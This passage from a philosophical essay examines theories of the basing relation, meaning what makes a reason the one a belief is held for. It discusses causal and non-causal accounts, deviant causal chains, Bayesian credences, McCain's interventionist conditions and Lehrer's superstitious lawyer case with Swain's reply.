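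A non-causal explanation would have to show why the person holds the belief, rather than why the belief is true or reasonable, and distinguish the reasons she uses from those she merely has. In Turri's example, a butcher named Butch can judge the weight of a piece of meat by eye as reliably as a digital scale. He looks at some meat on a scale and can see that it weighs about 25 pounds both from the display and from the meat itself. He forms his belief for only one of these reasons, and a non-causal theory has to explain what makes that one his reason.

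Entailment does not do this. If every juror believes that the defendant is guilty, it follows that the juror who tossed a coin believes it too, but we learn nothing about her reasons. Turri suggests that the relation between parts and wholes might work in some cases. For example, believing that it is cold and believing that it is wet may be parts of believing that it is cold and wet. He doubts that this will work in many cases. It is hard to see how it could apply to an inference from fingerprints to guilt, since the belief about the fingerprints is not part of the belief about the killing.

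One could also say that nothing further explains why one of Butch's reasons is the one he uses. On this view, which Turri calls *fundamentalism*, basing is a basic relation that makes a difference in its own right, as causation does. Turri finds it obvious that there must be some explanation, but concedes that he doesn't know how to argue for this. A fundamentalist might add that explanations have to stop somewhere. Even so, we already need causation for bridges and baseball, and using it for beliefs too is simpler than adding another basic relation.

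Neta's own proposal is the most developed alternative discussed here, although he leaves open whether basing is causal. He argues that basing is an explanatory relation that exists because the thinker treats it as justifying. So-Hyun mentally picks out a connection between her memory of the breed and her belief, and thinks of it as what justifies the belief. According to Neta, her doing so makes her memory explain the belief. He compares this to a wedding, where saying "I hereby pronounce you husband and wife" makes the couple husband and wife, and he therefore calls basing "conjuring".

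The comparison makes the proposal less odd, but a pronouncement creates a marriage because laws and customs give it that effect. It is less clear how So-Hyun's thought could make her memory explain her belief, unless the thought affects how she forms or maintains the belief. Toshiro's case adds to the difficulty, because he thinks that the CNN report justifies his belief, yet the report does not explain it. Neta can reply that Toshiro has not picked out a real explanatory connection, since there is none to pick out. But on Neta's account the connection exists only because someone picks it out, so he needs to say why Toshiro fails where So-Hyun succeeds. The natural answer is that the aphasia stops the report from influencing Toshiro's belief, but that answer appeals to causation.

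Other philosophers defend non-causal accounts without offering an explanation of this kind. Schönherr reports that Bondy and Carter simply reject the argument, and that Lehrer and Leite do not address it. Turri acknowledges that a better non-causal theory may yet appear. The second premise is therefore an inference to the best available explanation, and Davidson's challenge to identify an alternative is still a good one.

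### Forgotten evidence

If a reason must be part of a belief's causal history, we still have to decide which part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that tigers are native to Asia but has forgotten the source of that belief. The choice is difficult here because the source produced the belief but no longer sustains it.

Published definitions of basing differ on whether a belief can be based on forgotten evidence. Swain's definition covers reasons that a person has *or had*, so a forgotten geography lesson can still be the basis of her belief if it is among the belief's causes. Paul Moser's definition requires that her believing the evidence currently sustain her belief, and that she associate the two, so that she would turn to this evidence if she attended only to her evidence for the belief. Someone who has forgotten the lesson would not turn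 to it, so the lesson is not her basis on Moser's definition.

Swain's answer fits the Argument from Explanation well, since "she learned it at school" is a good explanation of why someone believes that tigers are native to Asia. It also lets the quality of the source matter. Suppose one person learned this from an encyclopedia and another from a cousin who makes things up, and both have forgotten where they learned it. They are equally confident now, but it is natural to think the first person's belief is better founded.

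One objection is that this view lets a reason justify a belief after the person has lost that reason. Many philosophers think a belief is justified only if the believer has a reason for it, and neither of these people could tell by introspection which of them had the good source. A theory on which only the original cause matters has the further problem that the juror who tossed a coin and later came to rely on the testimony would still base her belief on the coin toss. If both producing and sustaining causes count, she can base her belief on the testimony as well, but we then need to explain why the coin toss is no longer a basis for her belief when the forgotten lesson is still a basis for the belief it produced.

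The other answer is that people still have a reason, because they feel sure about tigers and such feelings have a good record. On this answer, justification depends only on the person's present state of mind, but the encyclopedia reader and the cousin's victim are equally justified if their memories have been equally reliable in general.

It also needs a causal claim that may well be false. Hardly anyone has consciously reasoned about tigers in this way. Even if the reason is available to them, a causal theorist must show that it sustains the belief. But people may feel sure that tigers are native to Asia because they already believe it. In that case the feeling is an effect of the belief and cannot be what sustains it, although the feeling could still reassure someone who had begun to doubt.

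Turri allows for "baseless" knowledge, which a person has without any reason, and one could classify the belief about tigers this way. The theory of basing would then have nothing to explain about it. But we would still need to say why learning from an encyclopedia is better than learning from the cousin, and we couldn't explain the difference by the believer's reasons.

### Reasons and degrees of belief

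So far we have treated belief as all or nothing. Bayesians work instead with credences, which they represent as numbers from 0 to 1. They hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, a requirement called *probabilism*. They also hold that she should update by *conditionalization*. When a juror learns some evidence E, her new credence in guilt, G, should equal her old credence in G on the supposition that E is true:

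new P(G) = old P(G given E) = old P(G and E) / old P(E)

Gibbs (2019), in *Basing for the Bayesian*, describes two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, who both hear and understand the evidence at a trial. Both already thought that guilt would be very likely given such evidence, say with a probability of 0.95. After the trial, both have a credence of 0.95 in the defendant's guilt, as conditionalization requires. But Miss Knowit has this credence because of the evidence, while Miss Not has it because the defendant looks suspicious. Miss Knowit's credence is better founded, and conditionalization leaves out this difference because the two women have the same probabilities before and after the trial.

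Probabilities also don't determine which belief is based on which. If the fingerprints make guilt more probable, then guilt makes the fingerprints more probable, since each claim holds exactly when P(guilt and fingerprints) is greater than P(guilt) × P(fingerprints). But a juror normally bases her view about guilt on the fingerprints, not the reverse.

A causal model can represent both differences. We can treat each juror's credences as variables and draw an arrow from one to another when changing the first would change the second. For Miss Knowit, an arrow runs from her confidence in the evidence to her confidence in guilt. For Miss Not, the arrow to her confidence in guilt runs from her impression of the defendant's appearance. If we lowered each woman's confidence in the evidence without changing her impression of the defendant, only Miss Knowit would become less confident of his guilt.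 On this picture, the arrows represent why a juror has the credences she does, while the laws of probability determine which credences she should have.

Gibbs argues, however, that Bayesians cannot simply add the causal theory to their own. Many epistemologists hold that a justified belief must be based on whatever makes it the right one to have. For the Bayesians he has in mind, a credence is right partly because it and all the person's other credences together satisfy probabilism. On a causal theory, the coherence of this whole set would have to cause the credence. But the set includes that credence, so it could not be coherent until the credence existed. If Gibbs is right, the causal theory implies that nobody's credences are justified, including Miss Knowit's. He adds that switching from producing to sustaining causes doesn't help.

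Saying that a *belief* about coherence does the causing doesn't help much either, because no one could check whether their beliefs are coherent. Gibbs cites a calculation that a machine using a truth table to test whether just 138 propositions are consistent would need more than twenty billion years, even if it read each line in the time light takes to cross a proton.

The obvious reply is that Miss Knowit only has to base her credence on the evidence. Gibbs answers with a case in which two people have the same credences in two claims that cannot both be true, say 0.3 and 0.2, and a credence of 0.5 that one or the other is true. The first person adds the numbers because she sees that the claims exclude each other, while the second gets 0.5 from reading tea leaves. The first has done better, but the difference need not lie in how they have used their evidence about the world. Gibbs concludes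 that Bayesians should reject the standard theories of basing, including the causal one.

A causal theorist can also deny that coherence has to be one of the person's reasons. Mr Ponens, the basketball fan from Turri's earlier example, infers that the Spurs will win from two premises. He follows a valid rule, but its validity is not a third premise on which he bases his conclusion. Likewise, the first person's credences of 0.3 and 0.2, together with her recognition that the claims exclude each other, can cause her credence of 0.5. The law of addition is the standard that her reasoning meets, and it need not cause anything. A causal theorist who gives this reply must reject the principle that a justified belief must be based on everything that makes it the right one to have.

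## Deviant causal chains

If a reason must help cause any belief based on it, we can ask whether causing the belief is also enough. It is not, as an example of Alvin Plantinga's shows. Plantinga suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, he drops his cup of tea, the tea scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts:

*belief that he sees Sylvia → nerves → dropped tea → scald → pain → belief that his leg hurts*

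The first belief in this chain helps to cause the last one, and so helps explain it. But seeing Sylvia is not Plantinga's reason for thinking that his leg hurts. He believes it because of the pain. This is a *deviant causal chain*, in which a reason causes a belief but the person does not hold the belief for that reason.

We might try to exclude the case by pointing out that seeing Sylvia is no evidence about anyone's leg. But people do base beliefs on bad reasons, as the juror with the quarter did, and chains can also go wrong when the reason is good. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, describes someone who hears thunder. His belief that there is thunder makes him nervous, so he trips, and tripping makes him look up and see lightning. Thunder is excellent evidence of lightning, but he believes that there is lightning because he sees it. (We have to suppose that he trips before he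 draws any conclusion from the thunder. Otherwise he would already believe in the lightning for that reason.)

Other causal theories have the same problem. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused his hold to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Turri adds that a murderer must cause a death in the right way, and that an object we see must cause our sensations in the right way. He thinks the causal theory of basing therefore shares its problem with respectable theories, but he still wants to know what the right way is.

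Requiring a reason to be a sustaining cause does not solve the problem either. It does seem to handle Plantinga's case, because once the tea has fallen, his leg would go on hurting even if he forgot about Sylvia. But Jewell also describes Steve, who believes that he has lost his job. This belief keeps him anxious, and the anxiety keeps his heart racing, his stomach upset and his back tense. Steve attributes these symptoms to flu. His belief about his job sustains his belief that he has flu, but it isn't his reason for believing that he has flu.

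A causal theorist can always add "in a non-deviant way" to the definition of basing. The definition then never misclassifies a case, but Jewell considers it question-begging, since it amounts to saying that the causation sufficient for basing is the kind that is sufficient for basing. So we have to check both whether a proposal classifies the cases correctly and whether we could apply it without already knowing which chains are deviant.

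### Awareness that the evidence supports the belief

Moser's definition, which Korcz quotes, covers only reasons that justify. A person's reason and her association of it with her belief must both sustain the belief "in a nondeviant manner". To associate the two, she must be directly aware that the reason supports the belief, and her disposition to turn to that reason when she considers her evidence must result nondeviantly from this awareness. She need not put the awareness into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to being aware of thirst before thinking "I'm thirsty". She also need not still have the awareness, as long as the disposition remains.

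The awareness condition excludes the Sylvia case by itself. Seeing Sylvia doesn't support the belief that one's leg hurts, so Plantinga cannot be aware that it does. The condition also excludes the thunder case if the listener trips before he has thought about what thunder means.

But suppose he does notice that thunder is a sign of lightning, and this thought frightens him so badly that he trips before concluding anything. His fear then keeps him staring at the sky, where he goes on seeing flashes. His belief about the thunder and his awareness of what it supports now both sustain his belief that there is lightning, but they do so through his fear. Only the word "nondeviant" in Moser's definition clearly excludes this version. McCain (2011) objects in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* that stipulating non-deviance acknowledges the problem without making any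 progress on it. This objection is right about the frightened listener, but a little harsh given how the awareness condition handles Sylvia.

Korcz objects that the awareness condition also excludes too much. Someone reads in an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots, and only later realises that her belief depended on other evidence, such as evidence that the textbook is reliable. She based her belief on this evidence before she was aware that it supported the belief. In another of his cases, a bar exposes its customers to subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels. A customer who responds reliably to such messages might know that the bar sells pretzels, although he has no idea why he believes it. The pretzel case is weaker, because one can doubt that a subliminal message justifies any belief. But the textbook case is ordinary, since hardly anyone reviews all the evidence on which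 a belief depends. Ye also appeals to the thinker's view of her evidence, but gives it a different causal role. On Ye's account, her belief that the reason supports the conclusion must cause the reason to cause the conclusion.

### Manifesting a cognitive trait

Turri first considers whether only the *proximate* cause of a belief, the one immediately before it, can be its basis. This excludes the Sylvia case, but it may also exclude perceptual experience, because electrical and chemical events in the brain may always come between an experience and a belief. Counting only mental causes, and requiring the reason to be the last of them, avoids this problem but still lets in some deviant cases. Wilt believes that his lettuce has wilted, and because of a random malfunction in his brain, this belief directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. His belief about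 the lettuce is surely not his reason for the belief about the Patriots.

Turri's own solution starts from the distinction between an outcome that *manifests* a disposition and one that merely happens because of it. A baby knocks a glass of orange juice off a table, and the glass breaks because it is fragile. A dinner guest knocks a glass carafe off a table, and Turri catches it because he knows that glass is fragile. The carafe therefore stays intact because it is fragile, but only the breaking manifests fragility. Similarly, a microwave oven can boil a cup of water in the usual way, or it can catch fire and boil the water with the flames. The boiling manifests the oven's power to boil water only in the first case.

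He applies this to belief. On his account, someone holds a belief for a reason exactly when the way the reason causes the belief manifests at least one of that person's cognitive traits.

A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs in certain circumstances. Examples include trusting what other people tell us and reasoning by *modus ponens* (inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q"). Some traits, such as a potter's habit of judging by feel that clay needs more moisture, come from practising a craft.

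In the Sylvia case, one link in the chain manifests a trait, because people are disposed to believe that they are in pain when they are. Turri replies that the whole relation between the reason and the belief must manifest the trait. He gives the example of a musician whose rousing performance of Mozart makes him want to dance well, so he trains and one day performs a lovely pirouette. The Mozart performance manifests his musical ability, but the pirouette does not. Plantinga has no tendency to treat Sylvia's presence as a sign of pain, so the relation between seeing her and believing that his leg hurts manifests no trait of his.

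Turri cannot treat the thunder case in quite the same way, because most people *are* disposed to infer lightning from thunder. The listener has the right trait, and the right reason causes the right belief. Turri has to say that the trait was present but did not manifest, as with the fragile carafe. That seems correct, but the obvious reason for thinking so is that the listener didn't infer the lightning from the thunder, which is very close to saying that he didn't base one belief on the other.

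Turri acknowledges that he treats manifestation as primitive, meaning he does not define it. He argues that every explanation has to use concepts we already understand, and that we can easily tell which of the glass and microwave cases involve manifestation. This defence is fair up to a point. We can understand the difference between the two microwaves without knowing anything about reasons, so his account connects deviance in belief to something more general. He tentatively extends it to any system that can succeed or fail, on which the system causes a result non-deviantly when its causing the result manifests a feature that enables it to produce such results in a normal environment. The account is less useful in hard cases, where our judgement about manifestation may follow our judgement about basing.

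Jewell offers a counterexample to Turri's definition. Patrick is distraught and believes that it is not worth getting out of bed. He is disposed to think such things when distraught, so his distress's causing the belief manifests a disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances. On Turri's definition, his distress is therefore one of his reasons for the belief. But Patrick may have no reason for the belief and hold it only because he is depressed.

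Turri could answer that this disposition isn't a *cognitive* trait, but he would then have to say what makes a trait cognitive. Jewell considers limiting cognitive traits to dispositions that produce knowledge when the belief is true and conditions are normal. This excludes Patrick's gloom, but it also excludes the disposition behind any belief held only for bad reasons, since such beliefs are not knowledge. The juror who relied on the quarter would then have no reason for her verdict, although the quarter clearly was her reason.

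Despite these difficulties, causal theorists now commonly appeal to dispositions, as Blake-Turner notes in a survey of acting and believing for reasons. Vahid, in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, rejects the existing attempts to exclude deviant chains by dispositions but defends a dispositional account of his own. According to *Dispositionen* (2017), a paper in German, requiring a belief to manifest a disposition to form similar beliefs in similar states does exclude deviant chains, but it also makes the causal requirement unnecessary. Turri's version is less exposed to this objection, because on his account the reason's *causing* the belief must manifest the trait.

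### Direct and actual causes

McCain tries to exclude deviant chains without using the word "deviant" or an undefined notion of manifestation. He borrows his account of causation from James Woodward, who defines causes by what would happen under interventions.

One factor is a *direct cause* of another, relative to a chosen set of factors, if some intervention on the first would change the second while we hold all the others fixed at some values. These need not be their actual values. A factor is an *actual cause* if its having the value it does is a cause of the outcome that in fact occurred. To test for this, we change the factor and see whether the outcome changes, while holding fixed any direct causes that lie off the route between them. (We may set these only to values that would not have changed the outcome by themselves, an allowance that matters for overdetermination.)

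McCain illustrates the difference with a fire. An agent plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen, but the device malfunctions. A short circuit in the wiring then produces a spark, which starts a fire.

| Factor | Present? | Direct cause of the fire? | Actual cause of the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working device | No | Yes | No |
| Short circuit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
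| Oxygen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The device is a direct cause because, in a room with oxygen and no spark, whether it works determines whether there is a fire. It is not an actual cause, because it did nothing. The short circuit is an actual cause, since there would have been no fire without it, but it is not a direct cause. It works only through the spark, so changing the wiring makes no difference if we hold the spark fixed.

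According to McCain, a person's belief is based on her reasons at a given time, in the way that justification requires, if and only if:

1. each of the reasons is a direct cause of the belief;
2. each of the reasons is an actual cause of the belief;
3. she would still hold the belief if we removed all its other direct causes and left the reasons as they are.

Suppose a juror believes that the defendant's fingerprints are on the weapon and that a witness saw him. She is also angry with him, and she believes he is guilty. In the first version, she believes he is guilty because of the two pieces of evidence together, and her anger has no effect. In the second, the evidence alone would have left her undecided, and she believes he is guilty only because she is also angry.

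| Intervention | Believes him guilty if anger has no effect? | Believes him guilty if anger is needed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Remove only the belief about fingerprints | No | No |
| Remove only the belief about the witness | No | No |
| Remove only the anger | Yes | No |

For the first condition, we hold the witness and the anger at "yes" and change the fingerprints to "no". Her belief in his guilt disappears in both versions, so her belief about the fingerprints is a direct cause. The same test gives the same result for the witness. These changes start from the actual values, so they also show that both reasons are actual causes. For the third condition, we keep both reasons and remove everything else that directly causes the belief. In the first version there is nothing else to remove, so she meets the condition and bases her belief on her evidence. In the second, removing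 the anger removes the belief, so she fails the condition. McCain's more general definition of basing, which covers bad reasons as well as good ones, uses only the first two conditions. On that definition, her anger is part of the basis of her belief in the second version.

McCain can easily handle the Sylvia case. If we hold the scald fixed, Plantinga would have the same belief about his leg whether or not he believed that he saw Sylvia. So the belief about Sylvia is not a direct cause of the belief about his leg, but the pain is.

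McCain does not discuss the thunder case, and what his account implies about it depends on the listener. Suppose the listener is a small child who has never connected thunder with lightning. If we hold fixed what she sees, her belief about the thunder makes no difference, so the account correctly implies that it is not a direct cause.

Now take an adult who knows the connection but is too frightened to infer anything. On McCain's definitions, he seems to meet all three conditions:

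1. Hold his fright and the sight of the flash at "no". A calm adult who hears thunder will infer that there is lightning, and one who hears nothing will not. So his belief about the thunder is a direct cause.
2. Let events run as they did, but remove the belief about the thunder. He does not take fright, trip, look up or see the flash, so he does not believe that there is lightning. The belief about the thunder is therefore an actual cause.
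3. Keep the belief about the thunder, and remove the fright and the flash. He is calm again, so he infers that there is lightning.

It follows that the listener bases his belief on the thunder, although he never made the inference. The thunder counts as a direct cause because of an inference he *would* have made, and as an actual cause because of his fall. McCain could add a factor for whether the listener actually draws the inference. But in ordinary reasoning this factor would also come between the premises and the conclusion, so no premise would be a direct cause of anything inferred from it.

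The choice of factors also matters in two cases that McCain compares. In the first, Sally's good reasons for a belief make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought causes the belief. McCain says she hasn't based the belief on her reasons, because the thought about butterflies comes in between. In the second, the brain state underlying her reasons causes another brain state that underlies no thought, which then causes the brain state underlying her belief. He says she has based this belief on her reasons, because it doesn't matter if the brain behaves strangely as long as the right mental states are connected.

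McCain gets these different verdicts by counting mainly mental states as factors. But he also accepts that neurological damage can affect basing, so he sometimes needs to include brain states. If we include the second brain state, Sally's reasons are no longer direct causes and the verdict reverses. His conditions are exact once we have a list of factors, but it is hard to see how to decide which brain states to list without asking which ones interfere with basing.

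### Whether basing is transitive

Requiring direct causes has a cost when people reason in more than one step. Suppose Sally reasons as follows:

1. Tom was on the night train.
2. If Tom was on the night train, he was in Leeds at dawn.
3. So Tom was in Leeds at dawn.
4. If Tom was in Leeds at dawn, he did not rob the bank in London.
5. So Tom did not rob the bank.

If we hold fixed Sally's belief that Tom was in Leeds, her beliefs in the first two premises make no further difference to whether she thinks he robbed the bank. They are not direct causes of her conclusion, so on McCain's account they are not part of its basis. Basing is therefore not *transitive* on this account. A belief can be based on a second belief, and the second on a third, without the first being based on the third. This is odd, because if someone asked Sally why she thinks Tom is innocent, she would naturally say that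 he was on the night train.

Ye makes the same point with a simpler inference. Intuitively, someone who infers "p and q" from "p and q and r", and then infers "p", has based her final belief on her first. Swain's definition of basing, by contrast, explicitly includes reasons further back in the chain.

McCain replies that the early premises are still Sally's reasons in a wider sense. They are her reasons for believing that Tom was in Leeds, which is one of her reasons for believing him innocent. Her belief that he is innocent is justified only if her belief about Leeds is justified, which depends on her beliefs about the train.

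This reply works for justification. If Sally had no good reason to think that Tom caught the train, her conclusion would also lack justification, as it should. McCain could also say that a belief is *indirectly* based on anything that a chain of direct bases connects to it. This would not make the Sylvia case one of basing, because Plantinga did not base his dropping the tea, or his scald, on anything.

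The reply is less convincing as an account of what someone's reasons are. Suppose another person knows the same facts and infers Tom's innocence from the train without thinking about Leeds. The train is then a direct basis for her conclusion but not for that of Sally, who is more careful. It seems strange that Sally would lose a reason by spelling out her reasoning.

But requiring basing to be transitive also has an odd result, since two beliefs that are partly based on each other would then each be partly based on itself. McCain imagines someone doing a crossword who believes that one across is "acidic" partly because she believes that one down is "airplane", and vice versa. He suggests that the two beliefs may hold each other up like two playing cards leaning together. It therefore seems better to distinguish direct from indirect basing, and to say which we mean when we ask for someone's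 reasons.

### Malfunctions

Wilt's lettuce is a problem for McCain as well as for the simpler proposals that Turri rejected. The belief about the lettuce directly and actually causes the belief about the Patriots, so it meets McCain's general definition of basing. McCain could accept this and say that Wilt's reason is terrible. But the juror who trusted the quarter treated it as showing something about the defendant, whereas Wilt need not see any connection between lettuce and football. Jewell gives a similar case, in which a brain lesion makes someone's belief that her coffee is bitter cause an unrelated belief, and concludes that direct causation is not enough for basing.

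On another approach, which Ralph Wedgwood proposes for inference, the reason must cause the belief *because* it makes the belief rational. He explains this by a general disposition to respond to whatever makes a conclusion rational. Since wilted lettuce does not make any belief about the Patriots rational, Wilt's belief does not meet this requirement. But neither does a belief held for a bad reason, so the proposal covers only rational inference, as Wedgwood acknowledges.

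Jewell argues that it also counts some beliefs produced by malfunctions as held for reasons. A disease deprives Carlos of his disposition to reason by modus ponens, but a lucky brain lesion then makes him move from premises to conclusions as the rule allows. He is again disposed to believe what his other beliefs make rational, but Jewell thinks he does not hold the beliefs produced by the lesion for reasons. This verdict is less obvious than the one about Wilt. If the lesion works reliably, and Carlos gives up his conclusions when he loses his premises, it seems to have repaired his reasoning.

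Jewell holds that believing for a reason is exercising a capacity to sustain one belief with another, and that the function of this capacity is to be sensitive to good reasons. A capacity can perform its function badly, so the view allows for believing for bad reasons. It also explains what is wrong in Wilt's case, where a malfunction bypasses the capacity. The obvious objection is that our mental capacities exist because they helped our ancestors survive, not because they track good reasons. Jewell answers that a capacity can have a cognitive function as well as a biological one. We still need a way to tell a capacity that is working badly from one that has been bypassed, and this problem is much like the question Turri left open about manifestation.

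Titus and Carter (2024) argue in *What the tortoise should do* that existing accounts of basing face a dilemma. Some appeal to a neutral process, which leaves out that basing is something a person does in response to the content of her reasons. Others appeal to a principle linking the reason to the conclusion, which demands too much thought from the believer and threatens a regress, since she may need a further principle to apply the first. Titus and Carter propose to explain basing in terms of knowledge and intellectual virtue. The first half of the dilemma applies well to McCain's account, because we can find out whether one belief directly causes another without considering what either is about. This is why a belief about lettuce can pass his test as a basis for a belief about football.

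## Reasons that support a belief without producing it

Wilt's belief about his lettuce causes another belief without being his reason for it. In 1971, Keith Lehrer published the opposite kind of case, in which someone seems to believe something for a reason that has no effect on his belief. If Lehrer was right, basing does not require causation.

### The superstitious lawyer

A town has suffered eight murders. The evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed the first seven, and everyone, including the lawyer, believes that he committed the eighth too. But the lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards. The cards indicate that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, so he comes to believe this. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves it, and recognises that the proof works.

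However, the proof does not affect his belief. The murders were so grisly that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants to think one person killed all eight victims and the police have found him. Only his faith in the cards overcomes this desire. Without the cards, he would still believe his client was guilty, even with the proof. Lehrer nevertheless held that the proof gives the lawyer knowledge of his client's innocence.

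The argument against the causal theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines, goes roughly as follows:

1. The lawyer is justified in believing that his client is innocent.
2. Someone is justified in holding a belief only if he bases it on a good reason.
3. The lawyer's only good reason for this belief is the proof.
4. So he bases his belief on the proof.
5. The proof neither produced his belief nor sustains it.
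6. So someone can base a belief on a reason that neither produced it nor sustains it.

Lehrer stipulates the fifth step, and the third seems safe as long as the cards are worthless. The second is the usual view that justified belief requires basing. Causal theorists have therefore mostly rejected the first. Goldman called the example "unconvincing". When he clearly imagined the lawyer relying solely on the cards, it seemed wrong to him to say that the lawyer knew, or was justified in believing, that his client was innocent.

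Robert Audi defended the same verdict with three observations, which Korcz quotes. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty despite good evidence of the client's innocence. If the client had been guilty and the cards had still indicated innocence, the lawyer would have believed him innocent. And if the cards had pointed to the client's spouse, the lawyer would have blamed the spouse. The lawyer's way of forming beliefs is unreliable, and he is lucky that it led him to a true one.

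Korcz replies that all three observations depend on the cards being unreliable. We can suppose instead that the cards are always right, that the lawyer knows this, and that his faith in them is rational. This answers Audi, but it damages Lehrer's argument. If the cards are a good reason, the third step is false, and we can no longer infer that the lawyer bases his belief on the proof from the fact that he is justified. Korcz suggests that the proof could still make him more justified, and that his sincere recognition of its force indicates that he bases his belief on it. But a causal theorist can say that the proof adds only to his propositional justification, since it gives him another good reason for the belief but is still not a reason for which he holds it.

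Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, defend only part of Lehrer's verdict. They concede that the lawyer may not know that his client is innocent, because he could easily have drawn a different card, but they think his belief can still be justified. They compare him to a driver who happens to look at the only real barn among painted fronts, and whose belief is well founded even though he too could easily have been wrong. The comparison is not very close, though, because the driver is using a good method in an unusual place, while the lawyer's method would be bad anywhere.

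Bondy and Carter also offer a simpler case. A lawyer has good evidence that her client is innocent, and she recognises this through careful reasoning. But brain scientists have made it impossible for such evidence to affect her beliefs about whether he is guilty. She would let it affect her if she could. Bondy and Carter think she has still inferred his innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a conclusion from evidence is enough to base the conclusion on it. They challenge causal theorists to explain why the evidence's lack of effect should matter when someone has made a normal inference.

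A causal theorist will answer that this isn't a normal inference. If the lawyer would have believed her client innocent whatever the evidence showed, she seems only to have noticed that her evidence agrees with her belief. Toshiro also thought that the CNN report justified his belief, yet his belief didn't seem to be based on it. Bondy and Carter can point out that Toshiro's aphasia stopped him from putting his evidence together, whereas their lawyer puts hers together. So the two sides disagree about what an inference is, which the case alone can't settle.

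People may also disagree about Lehrer's lawyer because they imagine him differently. It is hard to imagine a lawyer who accepts the premises of a proof and sees that they guarantee his client's innocence, but who would still believe the client guilty if it weren't for the cards. It is easier to imagine a lawyer in denial, who is convinced by the proof but can't admit it to himself until he sees the same answer in the cards. Or he may be too upset to follow the proof until the cards have calmed him. Both lawyers plausibly know that the client is innocent, but the proof helps to cause their belief. Only a lawyer who understands the proof, but whose belief is not even partly caused by it, is a counterexample to the causal theory, and it is much less clear that he knows the client is innocent.

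### When two reasons each suffice

The lawyer's proof has no effect on what he believes. By contrast, when two reasons overdetermine a belief, both cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such a belief as based on both reasons, provided that neither causal chain is deviant. The causal theory handles such cases easily, but they make it hard to find out what a person's reasons are.

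Suppose three jurors know about the fingerprints and the eyewitness and believe the defendant is guilty. Ruth relies on both pieces of evidence, and either would have convinced her. Omar relies only on the fingerprints, but he would have relied on the eyewitness if he had not known about the fingerprints. Paul believes it because he dislikes the defendant, and the evidence makes no difference to his belief. We can ask what each juror would believe without one or both pieces of evidence.

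| Evidence removed | Does Ruth still believe it? | Does Omar? | Does Paul? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fingerprints only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eyewitness only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | No | Yes |

Removing one piece of evidence at a time changes nothing for any of them. Ruth relies on both pieces, but when we remove one, the other still sustains her belief, so the test could wrongly suggest that neither matters to her. Removing both shows that Paul is different, because his belief survives. McCain's conditions allow for this because they let us test the effect of the fingerprints with the eyewitness testimony removed.

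But even removing both pieces of evidence doesn't distinguish Ruth from Omar. Each would believe the defendant is guilty as long as they had at least one of the two, even though the eyewitness testimony is one of Ruth's reasons and, on the causal theory, isn't one of Omar's. To tell them apart, we would have to know what happened between the evidence and the belief, such as whether Omar ever drew any conclusion from the testimony. The problem gets worse with more reasons. Ten reasons can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations, and testing them all would show which combinations *could* sustain the belief, but not always which reasons actually do.

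### Swain's account

Omar's unused testimony is a pseudo-overdeterminant of his belief, in Swain's terminology, and on Swain's account Omar bases his belief on it. Swain wanted to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while still explaining basing in terms of causes.

The lawyer is harder to accommodate than Omar. Without the fingerprints, the testimony would have led Omar to the same belief. Without the cards, the proof would not have led the lawyer to believe his client innocent, because his desire would have stopped it. Swain's exact definition deals with this difference. Where *c* and *e* are events that actually occur, *c* is a pseudo-overdeterminant of *e* if and only if:

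1. *c* is not a cause of *e*; and
2. there is a set of actual causes of *e* such that, if none of them had occurred *but c and e had occurred anyway*, *c* would have caused *e*.

In the lawyer's case, *c* is his having the proof and *e* is his believing that his client is innocent. The card reading actually caused the belief. Suppose instead that there had been no card reading, but he had still found the proof and believed his client innocent. He could not have had his strong desire to think the client guilty, because it would have prevented the belief. Since that desire was the only thing that stopped the proof from convincing him, the proof would have caused his belief. So on Swain's account, he bases his belief on the proof.

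The result depends on supposing that the lawyer has the belief anyway. Korcz points out that if the actual cause of a person's belief had been absent, he might have been run over by a bus and never formed the belief. This doesn't matter on Swain's definition, which covers only situations in which he does form it. Swain adds that the situation must otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one, especially in the person's beliefs and reasons.

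Jonathan Kvanvig, as Korcz explains, tested the definition by giving the lawyer more superstitions. Suppose the lawyer has also seen a fortune-teller, who told him his client is innocent. If we remove only the card reading, his belief would come from the fortune-teller, still not from the proof. Swain can solve this by removing the fortune-teller too. Suppose instead that the lawyer hasn't seen a fortune-teller, but that without the cards he would have read in the *National Enquirer* that his client is innocent, and believed it. Korcz answers that this is irrelevant, because Swain asks what would have caused the belief given the lawyer's actual reasons, which don't include the story.

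Korcz's own objection is more serious. He describes a lawyer who rejects the proof, which shows that her client could not have obtained the eighth murder weapon. The cards lead her to think that he is innocent solely because of his character, and to doubt the proof, so she decides that he did somehow get the weapon. She clearly does not base her belief in his innocence on the proof. But without the card reading, she would presumably have had no doubts and the proof would have convinced her, so Swain's account implies that she does base her belief on it. Swain could insist that we keep her doubts when we imagine that there was no card reading, but then they would have some other cause or none at all. Korcz argues that this would be a larger departure from the actual situation.

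To test whether a reason is the basis of someone's belief, Swain has us imagine the case without whatever stops the reason from producing the belief. In the two lawyer cases, this shows that a lawyer without the desire, or without the doubts, would have believed for that reason. But the reason does not explain the actual lawyer's belief, just as Pedro Martinez does not explain the result of a game he would have won if he had pitched.

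### The pendulum

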